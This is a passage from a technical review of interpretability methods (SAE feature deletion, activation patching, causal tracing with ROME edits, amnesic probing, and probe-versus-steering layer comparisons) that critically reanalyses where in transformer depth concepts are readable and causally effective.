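The number of later layers accounts for roughly the whole lead of early features under GemmaScope (29,000 against 4,000). Under BatchTopK the lead is a factor of 16, so about a factor of two remains unexplained. In Gemma-3-1B the leads are about 7 and 4, no more than the number of layers predicts. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded. The total effect, without dividing by the number of later layers, is still the right measure of how much a deletion disrupts the computation overall, but it is poor evidence that early features act more strongly on any given later layer.

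Counting the affected features separately in each later layer avoids the problem. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports these counts for Geneformer, an 18-layer model of gene activity in single cells. Deleting a feature in the first layer significantly changed about 200 to 215 features in each of the next five layers, and 58 in the last. For features from layer 5, the count fell from 191 in the next layer to 62 in the last. For features from layer 11, at a relative depth of about 0.6, it fell from 223 to 145. All three groups therefore changed a similar number of features in the next layer, and the earliest features have the highest totals mainly because they have more layers to act on.

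Neither gradient in the Gemma models peaks in the middle. In Gemma-2-9B, the average damage to the word's logit was about 0.2 in the first two layers and below 0.05 from layer 2 to layer 15. It then climbed to 0.62 at layer 39, a relative depth of 0.93. In Gemma-2-2B under BatchTopK, the effect kept growing with depth, although the most statistically significant results come from layers 6 to 9. Those layers have the most features to test, over 300 each compared with 71 to 166 from layer 15 onwards.

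### A different profile in Llama

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature lowers the word's logit less towards the output. The average loss in each quarter of its 32 layers, from first to last, is 0.76, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.32 logits. The largest loss is 1.83 at layer 1, and a second, broader rise reaches between 0.8 and 1.0 from layer 13 to layer 18. The late peak found in Gemma models therefore can't be generalised to all language models.

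The high value at layer 1 needs a further check. Cho and colleagues selected features whose directions resemble word embeddings, and perhaps deleting any direction of that kind would lower the word's score. They tested this at nine layers, using as controls the features whose directions came closest to the same embeddings without meeting the single-token criteria:

| Model and layer | Relative depth | Single-token features | Closest controls | Difference |
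|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 1 | 0.04 | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | 0.23 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 0.46 | −0.012 | +0.005 | −0.017 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 0.69 | −0.140 | +0.007 | −0.147 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 0.92 | −0.475 | −0.035 | −0.440 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 | 0.03 | −1.908 | −1.318 | −0.590 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 0.25 | −0.510 | −0.221 | −0.289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 0.50 | −0.974 | −0.337 | −0.637 |
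| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 0.75 | −0.404 | −0.217 | −0.187 |

In Gemma, the effect still rises with depth after we subtract the damage done by the controls. In Llama, the controls at layer 1 do about two thirds as much damage as the single-token features, and after the subtraction the middle layer has the largest effect by a small margin. This is the only sign of a middle peak in the single-word data. It comes from four layers, and the controls were poorly matched, since the closest ones in Llama were typically 0.51 lower in cosine similarity than the features they were matched to.

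The difference between the models may arise because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, whereas Llama-3.1-8B uses two separate matrices. A direction that resembles a word's embedding therefore also raises that word's logit directly in Gemma, but not necessarily in Llama.

### The same word under another SAE

The two models also use different SAEs, with the Llama features coming from a set called LlamaScope. Cho and colleagues found that results for the same kind of feature can vary greatly with the SAE. They applied the logit lens at the layer of the deletion and counted a feature as "recovered" if its word stayed within twice its former rank. A fall from first place to fifth also counted as recovery. Under LlamaScope, 96% to 98% of features recovered, compared with 62% to 71% for the Gemma models, apart from 91% for Gemma-3-1B under GemmaScope.

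The recovery rate is measured before any later layer can respond to the deletion, so it doesn't measure self-repair. A high rate means that the rest of the state still points to the word after the deletion, so the information was redundant within that layer. Deleting redundant features should have little effect on the output, but in Llama-3.1-8B, which has LlamaScope SAEs and a high recovery rate, the median deletion lowered the word's output logit by 0.37. That is over 100 times as much as in Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs. In the DeepSeek model, which also has LlamaScope SAEs and a high recovery rate, the median drop was only 0.003. LlamaScope SAEs were available only for the Llama and DeepSeek models, so this comparison can't separate the SAE's influence from the model's.

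Comparisons within one model are cleaner. In the two smaller Gemma models, Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of features that stood for the same word at the same layer, one from GemmaScope and one from BatchTopK. Up to layer 18, deleting the BatchTopK feature lowered the word by 324 ranks on average, while deleting the GemmaScope feature lowered it by 112. In later layers the two sets gave similar results overall, but the features in a pair could still differ a lot. For example, deleting the layer 22 feature for the word fragment "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38 in one set and 2.72 in the other.

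A TopK SAE rebuilds each state from a fixed number of active features, and this training setting can matter as much as depth. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues compared SAEs with the same total number of features but different numbers active at a time. Deleting a single-token feature lowered the logit by 0.152 on average with 25 active features and by 0.036 with 100, presumably because each feature has to represent more of the state when fewer can be active. The 0.152 drop, though measured near the bottom of the network, is more than half the late-layer average under GemmaScope.

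A depth profile from one set of SAEs therefore depends on both the model and the SAEs. The late rise in Gemma-2-2B is fairly secure because it appears with two differently trained sets, and a profile that appears with only one is weaker evidence. A single set also may not work equally well at every layer. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, reports that GemmaScope's performance varies substantially between layers of the same model. Its SAEs for earlier layers are best at making the model unlearn a topic, while probes restricted to a few SAE features do better in later layers.

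Selecting features by direction can pick a feature that is never active when its concept is present, so deleting it has no effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared 83 concepts with the directions in a GPT-2 SAE and found close matches for seven. One of the seven matching features had this problem. The sample is tiny, but the same problem could make a layer look unimportant. Cho and colleagues checked for it in Llama and found that all 2,872 selected features were active on their word at least once.

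### Features for more than a single word

Features for single words can be expected to matter in late layers, where the model selects its next word. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) tested a more abstract property, the language of a text, by deleting the two strongest features for a language at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model got worse at predicting text in that language and hardly changed on others. The damage was generally larger in later layers, except for English, where it was close to zero at almost every layer. Language features are also more strongly active in late layers, so removing the whole component along each direction makes a larger change there, which may explain part of the rise.

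This was the same model, with the same LlamaScope SAEs, in which deleting single-word features did less damage in layers closer to the output. The depth profile can therefore reverse when only the features and the outcome change. An earlier paper, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), found that the damage from deleting language-specific features varied strongly from layer to layer in both Gemma-2 and Llama.

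Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer questions both directly and after written reasoning. They identified the SAE features active at the answer position in both runs, deleted them from the direct run, and measured how much the answer's probability fell. The drop generally peaked in the middle-to-late layers and was smaller in the final ones. It stayed high across most layers in two Qwen3 models but was large in only a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

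These deletions removed whole sets of features. Deleting the same number of the most active features did only slightly more harm, so the shared set probably includes much of what the state contains at that position. In this way, the test resembles residual erasure more than the removal of one concept. Values may also be low in early layers because attention has not yet brought information from the question to the answer position, where the features are deleted.

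The clearest middle peak for single features is in a time-series forecasting model rather than a language model. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) studied this model, which has 24 encoder layers followed by 24 decoder layers. Deleting one feature raised the forecast error by an average of 3.05 at encoder layer 5, 5.15 at layer 11 and 3.73 at layer 23. The largest single increase, 38.61, was also at layer 11. But the median increases at those three layers were 0.95, 1.26 and 2.98, so the typical feature seemed to matter most at layer 23, the last encoder layer.

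Those medians are doubtful. When Mishra repeated the test with 200 features in the last encoder layer, nearly every deletion raised the error by the same 2.4. The method replaces the state with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction and compares the result with the untouched model, so the reconstruction error probably causes this constant increase. Deleting 64 features together is more informative. The error rose from 2.6 to 25.3 at layer 11, but fell from 3.6 to 2.7 at layer 23. This is good evidence that the middle of the encoder matters more than its end. However, the encoder ends halfway through the network, so the result is not evidence about features near the output.

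### Deleting several features at once

Deng and colleagues found signs of redundancy between features in Gemma-2-2B. In some layers, deleting the two strongest French features together hurt the model's performance on French text more than the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. Tests of single features will understate the importance of layers where such redundancy is common.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, deleted up to 15 features from GPT-2 Small at layer 9 of 12, using prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". For each of 16 names, an SAE contained a feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer. Deleting one of these features reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.67 logits on prompts with that answer, and barely affected other prompts. With 15 of these features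 deleted, the model still preferred the right name 98.4% of the time, and its average lead fell only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits.

Munigety takes this as a sign that the model has redundant routes to the answer. That may be true, and researchers have seen backup components in GPT-2 Small on this task, but deleting 15 features is weaker evidence than it sounds. The features belong to different names, so only one or two are relevant to any given prompt, and reducing a lead of almost 4 by 0.67 rarely changes the model's answer. A better test would delete everything at that layer that carries one particular name.

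Deleting a group of features that all serve the same task can do far more harm. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at a relative depth of 0.46. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model had to spot a pair among other words and give its label. Deleting nine features of a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. With a different SAE, accuracy was still 76.5% after 25 features were deleted. A small group of middle-layer features can therefore be essential to a task, but the study covers no other layer for comparison.

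Hoang and colleagues also deleted the same feature in many prompts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Of 239 features they had selected for tasks like this one, only three pushed the logits in a consistent direction. Of 10,632 features for facts about countries, 25 did. Inconsistency makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, because it has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A test that follows the logit of one fixed word would give such a feature an importance near zero, even if the model relied on it heavily.

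The strength of the effect can also change with the prompt. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the name features stayed almost as active, but the average effect of deleting one fell by more than half. A depth profile from one kind of text may therefore not hold for another, even if the features are just as easy to read.

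## Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching can show which token position holds the information at each depth, because a researcher can swap in an activation from another run at one position at a time. Most of the deletion studies didn't show this.

### One swap at every layer and position

This experiment repeats the three-run procedure from the Eiffel Tower example at every layer and position. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Louvre is in" for the clean run and "The Colosseum is in" for the altered one. If each landmark's name is a single token, the prompts differ at only one position. Each swap overwrites the whole state at one position after one layer, and its score runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the clean result fully restored). The scores form a grid, with one curve over depth for each position.

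### Scores that the architecture fixes in advance

Some of these scores are the same for every model, whatever it has learned. The model computes its logits only from the state at the final position after the last layer, so overwriting that whole state with its clean value restores the clean output exactly. Overwriting the landmark's state after the last layer has no effect, because no later attention layer can carry the change to the final position.

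At the bottom of the network the pattern is reversed. The landmark's starting vector is the only difference between the prompts, so swapping it turns one prompt into the other. The last word, "in", starts out the same in both runs, so swapping its vector changes nothing. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, the curves might look like this:

| Layers completed before the swap | Score at the landmark | Score at the last word |
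|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (fixed) | 0 (fixed) |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0 (fixed) | 1 (fixed) |

The curves show where information moves by where they change. In this example, between layers 8 and 24, attention moves most of the information about the landmark to the last word. Neither the high score at the bottom right nor the zero beside it shows how much the last layers contribute to the answer. The two scores don't have to add up to 1, since both positions may hold the information at once, or a word in between may hold it for a few layers.

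Swapping all the positions together would hide this. If a researcher swaps the whole state at every position after a given layer, the rest of the run is identical to the clean run, so the score is 1 at every depth.

The fixed score of 1 applies only to swaps of the whole state. If a researcher swaps only what one attention block or MLP adds, the score at the final position may not be high. The score at earlier positions after the last layer is still zero.

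### Causal tracing and the storage of facts

The claim that middle layers hold a model's factual knowledge goes back largely to experiments by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave the 48-layer GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In a method they called causal tracing, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, rather than using a second prompt, and then restored one clean state at a time.

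The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the peak at layer 15 (a relative depth of 0.31). Restoring states in the last layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects. Meng and colleagues call these effects unsurprising. The model computes its output scores from the final state at that token.

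They then restored attention and MLP outputs separately. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored an early state while freezing the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention did not produce this contrast. This is stronger evidence than the peak itself because it suggests that the middle MLPs do more than pass the subject's name along, and that the answer depends on this processing.

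Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in the name and add properties they recall about the subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory that returns a value v for a key k. The key is the MLP's internal activity at the subject's last token, and the value is an output that makes the model give a new answer. ROME replaces W with

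W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which other keys are common, and the edit uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible.

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but the field it gave for Robert Millikan, another physicist, did not change. Across 7,500 edits, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.4% of reworded prompts. Edits generalized best to new wordings at layer 18, a relative depth of 0.38. Meng and colleagues took this layer's closeness to the tracing peak as support for their account.

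### Does tracing show where to edit?

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison separately for each fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there.

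Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, for instance at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although edits within layers 4 to 9 generally work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

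Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last. That left little variation to explain, and much of it was probably the difference between the last layer and the others. But the result also held where edit success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The link was clearest in the task that added the same noise to the subject as tracing does, but the gain there was still only about 3 points.

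Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. They are unsure of this, because a model normally depends on information arriving in the right order. They still consider tracing a reasonable way to find where a forward pass carries information, but where to change that information is a different question. Tracing also pointed to the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens. To choose the layer, they advise ignoring the tracing result for each fact and always editing an early-to-middle MLP.

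Later researchers still used tracing to choose layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found higher scores for the first MLP, and edited that MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tried ROME at one layer after another in Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, which measures edit success directly and so doesn't depend on tracing being right. Neither approach resolves Hase and colleagues' objection to inferring the best layer from a trace.

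### How the set-up changes the curve

The height and position of a patching peak also depend on whether the researcher measures logits or probabilities. Suppose the logit difference, D, rises from −4 to 4 in four steps of 2. If only two tokens are possible, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), which goes from 0.02 to 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The probability therefore rises by 0.10, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.10, so a steady effect looks like a jump in the middle. Heimersheim and Nanda show something similar in GPT-2 Medium, where a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 became a jump in probability, which then levelled off.

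The logit difference is the preferred metric, but it also has a weakness. The altered run usually gives the wrong answer a high score, so a swap that merely damages the model can lower that score and look like a partial recovery.

The metric also affects which token appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda compared MLP effects at the last token of the subject's name with those at its middle tokens, again in GPT-2 XL. When they swapped in a different subject, the last token's effects were 4.33 times as large by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. So in a noise test like the one Meng and colleagues used, switching from probability to logit difference can make the middle of a name look more important than its end.

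Zhang and Nanda found an even larger effect from the type of corruption, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, a relative depth of 0.33, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped in another subject instead. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on the settings. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping tokens gave sharper peaks than noise did.

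Noise may disrupt more than the information under study. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Nanda used name prompts like Munigety's, ending in "John gave a book to". The attention heads that copy the right name normally put 0.58 of their attention on it. When noise corrupted the second mention of "John", they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered all of the model's performance after a token swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

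The number of layers patched at once also affects the results. Studies of factual recall often restore several neighbouring MLPs together, but Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak at layer 15 when they restored one at a time. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may complete a computation that none of them can do alone, or the wide patch may keep corrupted information out. Either way, a ten-layer window covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so its peak doesn't show which layer matters most.

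The results also depend on how the two prompts differ. Replacing "city" with "country" in "The Colosseum is in the city of" shows where the model handles the requested attribute, while translating the prompt into Italian shows where it handles the language. Both may have different depth profiles from that of the landmark.

### Three studies with different answers

Three studies found the greatest causal importance at different depths. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) studied the size of numbers. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) studied phrasing that linguists associate more with women or with men. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) studied how a model distinguishes a consequence ("so") from a contrast ("yet").

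| Study | Model | Intervention | Outcome | Where the effect was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | Llama-3-8B, 32 layers | Add to one direction that stands for number size | Probability of an answer | Layer 5 (relative depth 0.16), compared with layer 23 |
| Van Koevering and Field | Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | Swap a layer's activations between two phrasings | All next-token probabilities | Layers 0–7 (0 to 0.25) |
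| Bhattacharyya and Wein | Llama-3-8B, 32 layers | Swap activations at one position | Probability of "able" or "unable" | Early to middle layers at the connective; later at the final token, with a flip near layer 15 (0.47) |

Bhattacharyya and Wein's results are the clearest because they report two positions separately. Their model filled the gap in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning". Swapping the state at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in early-to-middle layers but not in later ones. At the final token, swaps had little effect in the lower layers, and the answer flipped around layer 15. The table for the Louvre and the Colosseum shows the same shift from the earlier token to the final one. Swapping MLP outputs alone had hardly any effect, so attention seems to move most of the information between positions. The test set had only 30 examples,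 but Mistral-7B showed similar trends.

They also conclude that the higher layers play a passive role, since swapping activations there can't reverse the answer. That may be true for swaps of attention outputs, but swapping the whole state at the final token after the last layer always brings in the other run's answer. So the flip near layer 15 shows when the information has reached the final token, but the whole-state curve can't show whether later layers do anything more with it.

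Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used more hedges, tag questions and words like "we", and tended to get plainer, less formal replies. They then swapped activations between the two versions and measured the KL divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities stay the same. The mean was 6.57 at layer 0, 5.89 at layer 15 and 5.44 at layer 22. The effect was strongest early on but fell by only 17% over most of the network.

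The standard deviation across prompt pairs was about 3.5 in the top layers. With 1,034 pairs, this gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the overall decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranking among the first eight layers means little. Van Koevering and Field don't specify which token positions they swapped. If the swaps covered most positions, the method would produce a nearly flat curve anyway.

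The values are also surprisingly large for two versions of the same request. If they are in natural-log units, a divergence of 6.5 corresponds to token probabilities changing by a factor of several hundred. The versions often differ in length, so a swap could disrupt the model by misaligning words. A control swap from an unrelated request would help separate that disruption from the effect of phrasing. Even then, the test would cover only one next-token prediction, while the behaviour of interest is the formality of a whole reply.

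Cacioli's experiment is closer to steering than to swapping activations. The model had to choose the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Cacioli fitted a direction for number size and added different amounts of it to the model's state. At layer 5, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.07 times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the distances between numbers followed a logarithmic scale most closely, the effect was only 1.22 times that of random directions. Cacioli concludes that the model uses the early representation for comparisons, while the late one is well structured but has little effect.

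The contrast may be smaller than it appears. Cacioli gives the shift at layer 23 as 0.1 points in a table but 1.1 points in the text, where random directions shift it by 0.9. Only the larger figure fits the ratio of 1.22. If that figure is correct, the effect at layer 5 is about two and a half times as large as at layer 23, not 28 times. In Mistral-7B, the effect was still 2.29 times that of random directions at the late layer, compared with 2.85 times at the earlier one. This comparison was also exploratory. Cacioli's planned test used plain digits, which both models compared almost perfectly, leaving little room for an effect.

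A weak effect at layer 23 doesn't prove that the late representation is unused. Cacioli notes that the model may use it in a way that a single linear direction can't capture. The direction is also uncertain, because Cacioli fitted it to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a perfect fit is easy. Cacioli fitted it at the number's own tokens. If the additions were also made there, attention may already have copied the number's size to the answer position by layer 23, and changing the original would come too late.

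### What a peak in the middle can show

These studies suggest that, in the tasks where researchers have followed single positions, the information behind an answer moves from the words that supplied it to the final position around the middle of the network. This agrees with the residual-erasure results of Csordás and colleagues, in which earlier tokens stopped mattering after about the same depth. For facts about a named subject, the frozen-MLP test also suggests that middle MLPs process the name before the model can use it to answer.

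A middle layer can score high even when the answer also depends on an earlier layer that scores low. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce "Prize". The neuron needs both inputs, as in the AND circuit described earlier, so restoring the head's output alone in a corrupted run has no effect. Restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back, so only the neuron scores high, although the model also needs the head.

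Whole-state patching also can't show whether middle features matter more than late ones. Its score at the final position has to reach 1 by the last layer, even if the last ten layers only pass the state along. The same limit applies to patching experiments on models that lie. A whole state also contains thousands of features, and a successful swap doesn't show which of them the model used. To find that out, researchers have to change one direction at a time and compare the result with how well a probe can read that direction.

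## Where a concept can be read and where it can be changed

A researcher who has a direction for some concept can plot two curves over depth. One shows how well a probe reads the concept at each layer, and the other shows how much the output changes when the researcher deletes the concept there or adds more of it. The curves often have different shapes, partly because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Probing therefore can't reliably replace interventions, even though it takes less compute.

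### Information the model holds but doesn't use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a 12-layer model from Google that predicts words from the context on both sides. For each of six linguistic properties, they trained a linear probe on the states after the last layer, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered states.

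They added two controls. In one, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the other, they gave the network the correct label back and retrained its output step. If word accuracy recovers, the deletion probably removed little else that mattered. Four of the properties gave these results, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word accuracy, intact | After deletion | After random deletion |
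|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can accurately detect phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but BERT predicts words slightly better when that information is deleted. Deleting part-of-speech information lowers its accuracy by 32 points. For grammatical dependencies, the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting random dimensions lowered accuracy almost as much, so that result is only weak evidence that BERT uses dependency information to predict words.

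Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was 0.085. With only six points, the data are still compatible with a fairly strong link in either direction. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they are a clear case of readable information that the output step does not use.

Even that case applies only to the last layer and to a set-up in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.3%. BERT seems to make a little use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden.

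They also deleted properties at each layer in turn. When the word was hidden, deleting part of speech hurt performance most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. When the word was visible, probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but deleting it hurt performance most at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points.

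Later layers could partly rebuild the deleted information. With the word visible, deleting part of speech in one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was deleted in a higher layer. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer may recover the property from whatever remains. A weak effect of early deletion may therefore mean that BERT rebuilt the information, much as in the self-repair experiments.

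### Two peaks in different places

People who steer a model often choose the layer where a probe does best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on three models that accept text, sound and images, using 375 samples expressing five emotions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they trained probes on sound or images and applied them to text, so a layer scored well if it represented emotion in a form shared across input types. To measure steering, they added an emotion direction at one layer while the model wrote, and a separate classifier rated the emotion of the output.

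| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (relative depth 1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

(Layer numbers here start at 0, and the relative depths divide by the number of the last layer.)

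Before extending the test to all three models, Wang and colleagues decided to call the curves dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was 0.30 or higher. Layers that were better for reading thus tended to be better for steering, even though the best layer for each differed.

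In Qwen2.5-Omni, the distance between the probing and steering peaks also looks less important because the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. The last seven layers added very little. Choosing the first layer where the probe's accuracy levels off, rather than the layer where it is highest, would have given the right layer for steering. MiniCPM is a stronger counterexample to the habit of steering where the probe scores highest, because its probe did best nine layers before the steering peak.

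The best layer for reading a concept depends on the reading tool as well as the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the accuracy of one such tool, the logit lens, with the effect of steering across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The lens did not find the right token in layers 0 to 15, began to find it in layers 18 to 24, and was most accurate at layer 23 or 24 for four of five kinds of task. For geography, the lens reached only 28% accuracy at best, while a small nonlinear network trained as a probe reached 100%.

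### What the 26-fold gap compares

The headline result of Wang and colleagues is that steering in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni is about 26 times as strong as steering at the best layer for reading. The figure comes from these tests on 30 prompts, where the effect is the rise in the classifier's average probability of joy:

| Where they added the joy direction | Effect | 95% interval | Effect of a random direction |
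|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| Layer 18 alone | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| Layer 27 alone | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

Dividing 0.549 by 0.021 gives 26, but the first number comes from four pushes and the second from one. Wang and colleagues argue that position matters more than the number of layers, since moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by seven. That ratio is unreliable because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result. In plain differences, moving the push adds 0.13 and the three extra layers add 0.40, so about three quarters of the gap comes from pushing in more places. Pushing at four late layers would help to separate the effect of position from that of the number of layers.

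Their single-layer sweep is a fairer comparison. They steered at each of the 28 layers separately, for three emotions, with 20 prompts and five random seeds per setting. The effect for joy peaked at layer 18 (+0.194) and was close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. Anger peaked at layer 17 (+0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (only +0.040). Picking the highest of 28 noisy values somewhat overstates the peak, but the joy result agrees with the separate test at layer 18.

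Moving one push from the last layers to the middle raises the probability of joy by between 13 and 19 percentage points, which is enough to matter when choosing a layer. For sadness, the gain is so small that the exact location of the peak means little.

### Readable enough, with enough layers left

Wang and colleagues suggest that steering needs two things at once. The layer must already represent the concept well enough for the push to mean something, and enough layers must follow to act on it. They write this as

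effect(l) ∝ max(0, p(l) − θ) × max(0, N − l − τ)

where p(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l, N is the number of the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they set θ to 0.54 and τ to 0, and N is 27. Suppose the probe's accuracy were 0.55 at layer 14, 0.58 at layer 20 and 0.59 at layer 27 (invented values). The products would be 0.01 × 13 = 0.13, then 0.04 × 7 = 0.28, and finally 0.05 × 0 = 0. Steering would work best at layer 20, although the probe does slightly better at layer 27.

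The formula predicts the correct peak layer for Qwen2.5-Omni and misses by one layer for Phi-4. This is weak support, because Wang and colleagues fitted both thresholds separately for each model, and two adjustable numbers can easily reproduce one peak. For MiniCPM, the formula predicts layer 10, but steering peaks at layer 19, nine layers after the layer where the probe does best. No choice of thresholds could have fixed this, because neither factor can be higher in a later layer than it is at the probe's best layer, so the predicted steering peak never comes after that layer.

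They also used the logit lens to find the layer at which Qwen2.5-Omni selects an emotion word. The word typically ranked in the tens of thousands until layer 22 and entered the top 50 at layer 23. They argue that the best place to steer is just before layer 23, where the model has represented the emotion but has not yet turned it into a word. This explains why it is hard to steer this model at its last layers with this kind of direction. If the explanation held in general, steering at the last layer should fail in other models too.

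### A speech model where the curves agree, and one where they don't

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) made an independent comparison using three speech recognition systems that make more errors for some groups of speakers. They probed each of 24 layers for the speaker's sex, age and accent. They also pushed the states of the group with more errors towards those of the group with fewer, and checked whether the system got more words right.

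Probe performance can be a good guide to which layer to steer in one set-up and useless in another. In Whisper, the rank correlation across layers between how well a probe identified the speaker's sex and how much steering helped was 0.004. The probe did best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. In HuBERT, the same correlation for age was 0.64, and the probe did best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12.

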